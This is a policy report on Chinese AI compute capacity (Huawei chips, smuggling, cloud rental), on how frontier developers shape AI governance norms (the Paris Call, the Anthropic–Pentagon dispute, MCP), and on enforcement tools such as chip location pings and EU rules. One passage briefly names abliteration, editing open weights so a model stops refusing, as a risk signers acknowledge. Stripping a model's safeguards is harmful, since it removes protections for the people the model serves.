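Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimates 805,000. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much compute.

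Part of the problem is manufacturing. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines away from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, and SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Large chips are especially hard to make because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres come out working, the same density of defects would leave

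0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%

of 665-square-millimetre pieces working, but about 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones. Huawei's previous AI chip, the 910C, used two pieces of about the larger size. The 950 uses two of about the smaller, probably for this reason.

Memory is an even tighter limit. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only recently begun to expand production of high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei has relied on foreign stock. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

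| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles, stretched by earlier smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The exact mix of chips is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. But about a third of the chips depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

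With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 200 times smaller than Nvidia's. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200.

By 2028, Nvidia's lead over Huawei in memory should shrink to about 11-fold, but its lead in compute per gigabyte should grow to about 9-fold, leaving a gap of roughly 100-fold in total compute. More memory alone therefore won't let Huawei catch up. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic to get around SMIC's limits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030.

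The shortage is visible in the size of data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the 1.112 million that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives for the data centre of that name. Horinger's computing equipment needs about 18% as much power as Colossus 2's, and the site cost about 18% as much to build. Per unit of compute, Horinger therefore takes roughly two and a half times as much power and money.

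Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a larger Ascend site than Horinger, elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. ByteDance may own and use the site.

Even 7% of Colossus 2's capacity is enough to train a strong model. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculated that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model on K3's scale in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. On paper, those chips equal about 25,000 H100s, less than a third of Horinger's capacity. But Horinger's older chips might not work as well together, and Huawei may need them for other customers.

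There is already one example of a large model trained on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses about 48 billion per token and learned from more than 35 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found the claim plausible and estimated that the final run took about 33 days, probably on chips like Huawei's older Ascend 910B. Meituan has not disclosed how long training took or how much time it lost to failures. LongCat 2.0 is much weaker than the leading models, at around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

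Other developers have had more trouble. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

Ascends are more competitive at running models than at training them, because running models depends more on memory bandwidth. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300 is worth about three 950DTs for running models but eight to ten for training them. This fits DeepSeek's reported plan to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) reported that the company intends to use them to answer users and has no current plans to train on them. The order is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait.

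A domestic programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-class chips for much of a year. China could probably supply that many now if it gave one developer priority. Competing with the largest American developers is much harder. Even if Huawei gave its entire 2026 output to one company, leaving none for other Chinese developers, that company would add about three-quarters of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

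In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at least seven times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but less than a fifth of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Chinese chips could therefore support a developer the size of today's frontier developers within a few years, but American developers will probably have far more compute by then.

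### Smuggled and rented chips

Restricted American chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, although most remain unproven in court and some of the chips may not have arrived.

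Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Trade records also point to a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

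The middle estimate is close to what SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025, but the smuggled chips went to many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. But the largest alleged case involved about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger has. A developer that received all of those chips could train a model like K3. To keep up with OpenAI, it would need several times as many and a fresh supply every year, despite prosecutions that have already disrupted several major smuggling operations.

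Exporting restricted chips to China without a licence breaks American law, but selling them inside China is legal there.

Renting chips abroad was legal until recently and gave Chinese companies access to large, modern clusters. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several cases. Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to train their latest models. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train one. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company.

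Tencent's deal alone provides roughly 35,000 H100-equivalents, which could pre-train a model of K3's scale in about three weeks if everything ran well. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total, but the market is large enough to matter. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent.

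Such deals are now much harder to make. The November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to get a licence beyond a limit of about 760 H100s, and Tencent's deal is more than 40 times that limit. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step. The rule's effect on chips already in place will become clearer in early 2027, when the grace period for existing operators ends. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so a lot of money is at stake.

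A sale of chips between two American companies within the United States is not an export. Tan wrote in May that this left the Commerce Department with few tools to stop Chinese customers from renting those chips in American data centres. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give the department the power to stop such rentals, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate.

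A Chinese frontier developer could rely on rented compute only if Washington granted licences for large clusters or failed to enforce the rule. Small rentals are a poor substitute, because matching Tencent's deal would take more than 40 rentals just below the limit, and DiLoCo's experiments suggest that splitting a run into that many parts would waste a lot of compute.

Washington could also reduce the need for workarounds by approving more legal sales. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. The January 2026 rule allows applications for such sales, but Beijing has shown little interest in the H200 and has told Chinese companies to use more domestic chips.

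Even with smuggled chips, China has much less compute than the leading American developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI to estimate the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. A separate estimate by the author's colleague, based on supply, was nearly the same.

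### The hardware needed to run a large open model

Somebody who downloads an open model avoids the cost of training it but still needs chips to run it. The 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot AI lists for K3 fill about 1.4 terabytes in the 4-bit format that SemiAnalysis also records. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5,

or at least 18 chips. The slightly larger published file would need 20.

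K3 uses only a few experts for each token, which saves computation but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of the weights have to be available at high speed. The chips also need room for the model's working record of each conversation, which can be as long as a million tokens. These memory requirements help explain why Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips.

At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 per Nvidia B300, 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million. The same number of Ascend 950DTs would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed $20,000 each, but would run the model more slowly. Neither figure includes servers, networking or electricity. A university or medium-sized company could afford such a system, but very few individuals could.

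These requirements are tiny compared with those for training. Huawei's 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could hold K3's published weights. Huawei will make hundreds of thousands of these chips this year. Even under the November limit on renting, a Chinese company could rent enough H100s to run 11 copies of K3, at 64 chips per copy.

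## Whether compute and talent confer the power to set norms

A company that can afford to train frontier models may also end up deciding how everyone else is expected to build, test and release them. The argument that it will has three steps:

1. Only a few companies can build frontier models.
2. Officials who want to write rules for those models need the companies' knowledge and their consent.
3. Officials therefore start from what the companies already do, and those practices become the norm for everyone.

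The claim that few companies can build frontier models holds up well, although several Chinese developers are only months behind the American leaders. The claim about officials is weaker because they can need a company's knowledge without needing its consent. A legislator may have to ask OpenAI how it tests a model for hacking skills, but can still vote for a law that OpenAI dislikes.

### From company policies to law

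The best evidence for the argument is the history of safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer lists the abilities it would consider dangerous in a model, explains how it will test for them, and says what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Within two years, an idea that a few companies had adopted voluntarily became law:

| Date | Step | Who it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks | Each company itself |
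| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu, now Z.ai |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice asked for a framework | Developers of the most capable models that signed |
| From September 2025 | California, and then New York, passed laws requiring one | Large developers, whether they agreed or not |

Officials made the framework compulsory, but at each step the developer still wrote its own and chose most of the thresholds in it.

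The idea came partly from outside the companies with a lot of compute. When Anthropic published its framework, it credited ARC Evals, a small research non-profit now called METR, with key insights. METR had the expertise to design such a policy, but it needed a frontier developer to adopt the policy before governments took it up.

An earlier set of promises spread from the leaders to other companies in much the same way. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test models before release, protect them from insiders, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, made matching commitments that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

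Four of the original seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) also founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models and managing their risks. It set out to admit only companies that build frontier models, so a university laboratory or a volunteer project could advise it but not join.

Some companies can also read official standards that are withheld from everyone else. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House shared its August testing framework only with a select group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A start-up outside that group can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen, and academics can't check whether the tests are any good.

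### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signers, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, listed nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared.

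The companies on the later list are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Of the five developers with the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. By Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, they had

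(1.74 + 1.19) ÷ 6.13 ≈ 48%

of the compute that the five used between them. No Chinese developer signed either, so the Call has no support from the companies that publish most open-weight models near the frontier.

The text supports the idea that company practice becomes the norm. It lists the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets outsiders test its models might not have to change anything.

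The wording on open weights is even softer. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example by editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests (abliteration). The Call says it is important to deal with this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but doesn't say how. Mistral and Hugging Face, which both signed, would have had good reason to resist anything stricter.

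Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification", a word missing from the Canadian version, among the areas that urgently need results, but creates no new body to carry it out. The French safety organisation CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Six weeks earlier, technology executives had signed a different accord after a meeting at the White House. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported that the accord was only "morally binding". When several voluntary agreements are available, a company can choose the least demanding one.

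### Refusals, and laws that companies opposed

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, arguing that it went far beyond the law it was supposed to help companies follow. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act still applies to both companies, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

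California's experience better indicates how much developers' consent matters. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that failed to. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Industry groups objected to that bill too, although Anthropic endorsed it.

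The industry could not keep California from regulating frontier models. But the law eventually enacted was much closer to what the leading companies were already doing, probably in part because of their opposition. The companies' consent seems to affect what a law requires more than whether one passes.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold its most powerful customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), to limits on how it used Claude. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

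American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical means of enforcing this, because it could not see the department's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

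- **Autumn 2025.** The department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.
- **9 January 2026.** The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
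- **27 February.** Anthropic had refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.
- **27 August.** Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.
- **25 September.** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one.

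According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the appeals court majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling remained in effect. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

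There is a reasonable argument for the department's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote that a military supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that operations depend on. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Anthropic's chief executive. This is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

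Anthropic could refuse the department's terms but couldn't impose its own, largely because the department had other options. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal with the department.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company shared Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to enforce them by keeping its models in the cloud, updating its monitoring systems and having researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. In principle, that would be stronger than a usage policy Anthropic could not police. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

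Capability gave Anthropic some bargaining power. After it announced Claude Mythos in April, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model, and White House officials discussed working with the company. But the department kept defending the blacklisting in court. When several companies can supply nearly the same thing, a large buyer can set the norm by choosing among them, unless they all insist on the same terms.

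### When researchers can move their employers

Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to get their companies to hold out together. More than 200 of them had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. It also reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had separately written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

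The open letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026), and some employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's deal with the department, but the deal went ahead.

Staff have had more success in the past. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days.

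The 2023 revolt worked because OpenAI stood to lose almost all its staff, and because Microsoft had offered them jobs and the compute to continue their research. In 2026 only a small part of either company's workforce signed the letter, and most signers did not threaten to leave. Researchers are hard to replace as a group, but an employer can usually manage without a few of them.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before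 safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't easily judge who was right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while doing what they considered their job. Either way, OpenAI decided how much its safety staff could tell an outside evaluator. A month later it signed the Paris Call, which says companies need reporting lines that "protect internal researchers".

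### Norms that spread through use

Many norms spread because people find a tool useful, without anybody signing a declaration. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to other software, such as a calendar or a company's database. Suppose 20 AI applications each need to work with 500 tools. If every pair needed its own connection, developers would have to build

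20 × 500 = 10,000

connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, which makes 520.

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block as part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Being a leading developer surely helped Anthropic get attention for MCP, but its competitors could adopt the protocol without paying Anthropic or depending on its models, and they later got a share in running it.

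A protocol can also recommend how people should use AI. MCP's specification says that a person should be able to refuse when a model tries to use a tool. But it states that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles, so each application's developer decides whether to follow the advice.

Other standards came from people with very little compute. Hugging Face created Safetensors, now a common format for publishing weights, because files in an older format could run hidden code when opened. The programmer Georgi Gerganov and volunteers designed GGUF, the format in which many people download compressed models for home computers. Neither group had trained a frontier model, but they could set a standard because they wrote software that other people wanted to use.

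A model's default behaviour spreads with its weights. Webster notes that Chinese models come with some political discipline built in. A school in Kenya that downloads one also gets its answers about Chinese politics, unless somebody fine-tunes the model to change them. Most users never do this, so a developer's choices about what a model refuses or avoids can reach far more people than the developer's customers.

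Licence terms spread more slowly because other companies have to copy them. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate a separate agreement, but this will become a norm only if other open developers adopt similar terms. Many of Moonshot's competitors still use standard free licences, so customers can easily avoid the requirement by using those competitors' models.

### The comparison with Huawei

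Sharma compares countries' dependence on the next release of an open model with their earlier dependence on Huawei for telephone networks. Chinese state banks financed customers' purchases of Huawei equipment on terms that competitors couldn't match. Once the equipment was installed, Huawei had influence over the technology's future. It came to lead in declared patents that other companies need to build 5G equipment, and it could propose changes to the internet's basic design at the UN's telecommunications agency.

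The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and Congress had to find another $3 billion. The work is still unfinished after six years. American officials had feared spying, but Sharma says there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. She thinks Huawei's power came from being the supplier everyone had to return to.

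Ethiopia shows why a country accepts such a deal and how it can recover some bargaining power. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese company, offered $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without asking the government to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But ZTE gained so much leverage that the government split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

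Sharma sees a similar package forming around Chinese AI models. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. If a ministry's engineers, software and chips are all suited to one family of models, that family's designers will make many technical decisions for the ministry.

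Sharma acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its supplier does, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. South-East Asia's main regional models were deliberately built on both American and Chinese models.

The history of open models also suggests that switching has been easy so far. Developers moved from Meta's Llama to Chinese models much faster than any country has replaced its telephone network. A government system that has passed security tests and been adjusted over years would be harder to replace than a start-up's chatbot, but few such systems have existed long enough to show how much harder.

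American pressure can also restrict a country's choices. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, but withdrew the announcement within a day after the United States objected.

### Smaller states, academics and volunteers

Most countries have little say in what frontier developers do. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call but has no frontier developer to hold to the promises. On 21 September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("Call to strengthen control of AI"). France, which hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later, was not one of those countries.

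Some countries hope to gain influence by building frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, presented by the Paris Peace Forum (2025), proposes that countries pool their computing infrastructure, data and researchers. The proposal, made by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and research institutes in Canada and Europe, largely accepts that capability brings influence. It would be expensive, because even a modest partner would be competing with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

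China has offered smaller states a different route through the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Members could take part in writing rules as well as receive the promised help with technology and training. Sharma describes the organisation as diplomatic support for the same strategy that spreads Chinese models and chips. A poor country might still gain more from joining than from staying out, but it would be negotiating norms in a body promoted by its main supplier.

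The United Nations is less dependent on any one supplier. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance open to every member state, but neither can make binding rules.

Academics have mostly had to rely on advice and public appeals. Four research and civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero, supported the Paris Call. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on international limits, has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. Its *Individual Signatories* list includes Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai. His signature shows that support for such limits extends to Chinese developers, but Z.ai itself did not sign the Paris Call.

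Volunteers who maintain open-source software are harder to include because nobody can make promises for all of them. Hugging Face signed the Paris Call for itself, but it can't make commitments for the people who post models on its site. Volunteers who dislike a new rule can also copy a project and continue it elsewhere. The Call raises concerns about stripped safeguards, which partly involve tools that these volunteers write, and none of its signers can tell the volunteers to stop.

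## Enforcing norms on chips, clouds and large developers

Enforcement points are the people, firms or equipment through which somebody can impose a norm or check that it is followed. A government can inspect an Nvidia shipment, an Amazon data centre or OpenAI's safety reports, but it cannot track every volunteer who edits an open model. Enforcement points are most useful while a few companies still hold everything needed to build and run a model.

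### Checking where chips go

Selling restricted chips to China without a licence can already bring severe penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the sale. But the Bureau of Industry and Security first has to discover the violation, for example that chips sold to a company in Malaysia have ended up in Shanghai.

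The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to make that easier. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted that August would give the Commerce Department a year to require that a way of verifying a chip's location be in place before the chip is exported. Licence holders would also have to notify the government about diverted chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that hold the chips, or an electronic "ping" that the chip answers.

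Inspections are reliable but slow, and a dishonest company can sign a false statement. A ping is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within

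200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

of the server. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could easily answer a server in Singapore in that time. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled the chip, since ordinary network delays could explain it, but a fast one rules out Shanghai unless somebody has extracted the key.

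The chip industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. Dorsey (2026) noted in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers of the timing method had already demonstrated it on H100s. On 30 November Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although a determined smuggler may still evade it.

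The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the tracking mechanism itself. The risk is real, because any new function in a chip can have flaws, but how serious it is depends heavily on the design. A chip that only responds to a timing test gives an attacker much less to exploit than one its maker can switch off remotely.

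The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by voice vote on 26 March, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In July, Senate leaders were preparing to add it to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed that plan on 3 December, and his was the last approval it needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of the measures gave at least a couple of them as much as a 65% chance of passing.

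Two other bills would accompany it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines, and would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. In May the Senate also passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Informants can reveal false invoices and shell companies, which pings would not detect.

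According to Faisal, the latest version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring might still depend on companies' own reports. Even the strictest version would miss chips that smugglers have already delivered, and it would not affect Huawei's chips. A smuggler could also disconnect a chip from the internet, and the government would then know that the chip was offline but not where it was.

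### Checking who rents them

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that the company using it is Malaysian. Confirming that requires checking the cloud provider's customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies selling large amounts of compute follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks, which must establish who owns an account and report suspicious activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs.

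Clouds are well placed to do this because they already keep billing records. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak at 16 bits. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours,

or 10,000 chips for about a month. A cloud company can't overlook an order of that size, and it doesn't need to read the customer's data or code to notice it.

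The November 2026 rule on remote access uses the same advantage, but requires whoever sends chips to the data centre to get a licence. Violations carry export-law penalties. The rule depends on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers, which is limited to what the data centre tells it and what it finds out itself. A Chinese developer could rent through a Singapore-registered company whose real owner is hard to trace.

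The rule also allows a cloud to rent a Chinese company up to about 760 H100s, enough for the final training run of a strong open model. At the same speed, that many chips would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and just over a year to perform 10²⁵. The developer would need more compute for experiments, and its model would be out of date by the time it finished.

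Identity checks work better for chips than for access to finished models, as Anthropic's trouble verifying users' nationality and stopping fraudulent accounts suggests. A cloud provider renting out 10,000 chips has far fewer customers to check than a company selling model access, and each customer brings in enough money to justify the checks.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to chip rentals it does not yet cover, and the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the first bill would require universities to get licences for their foreign students. Applying the rule only to large rentals would avoid most of that problem, since few student projects need hundreds of H100s for months.

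### What the EU requires of developers

The EU AI Act divides general-purpose models into two groups. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Ai2's Olmicro 2.7B, trained with about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, falls just below the compute threshold. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

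The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its abilities and how many people use it.

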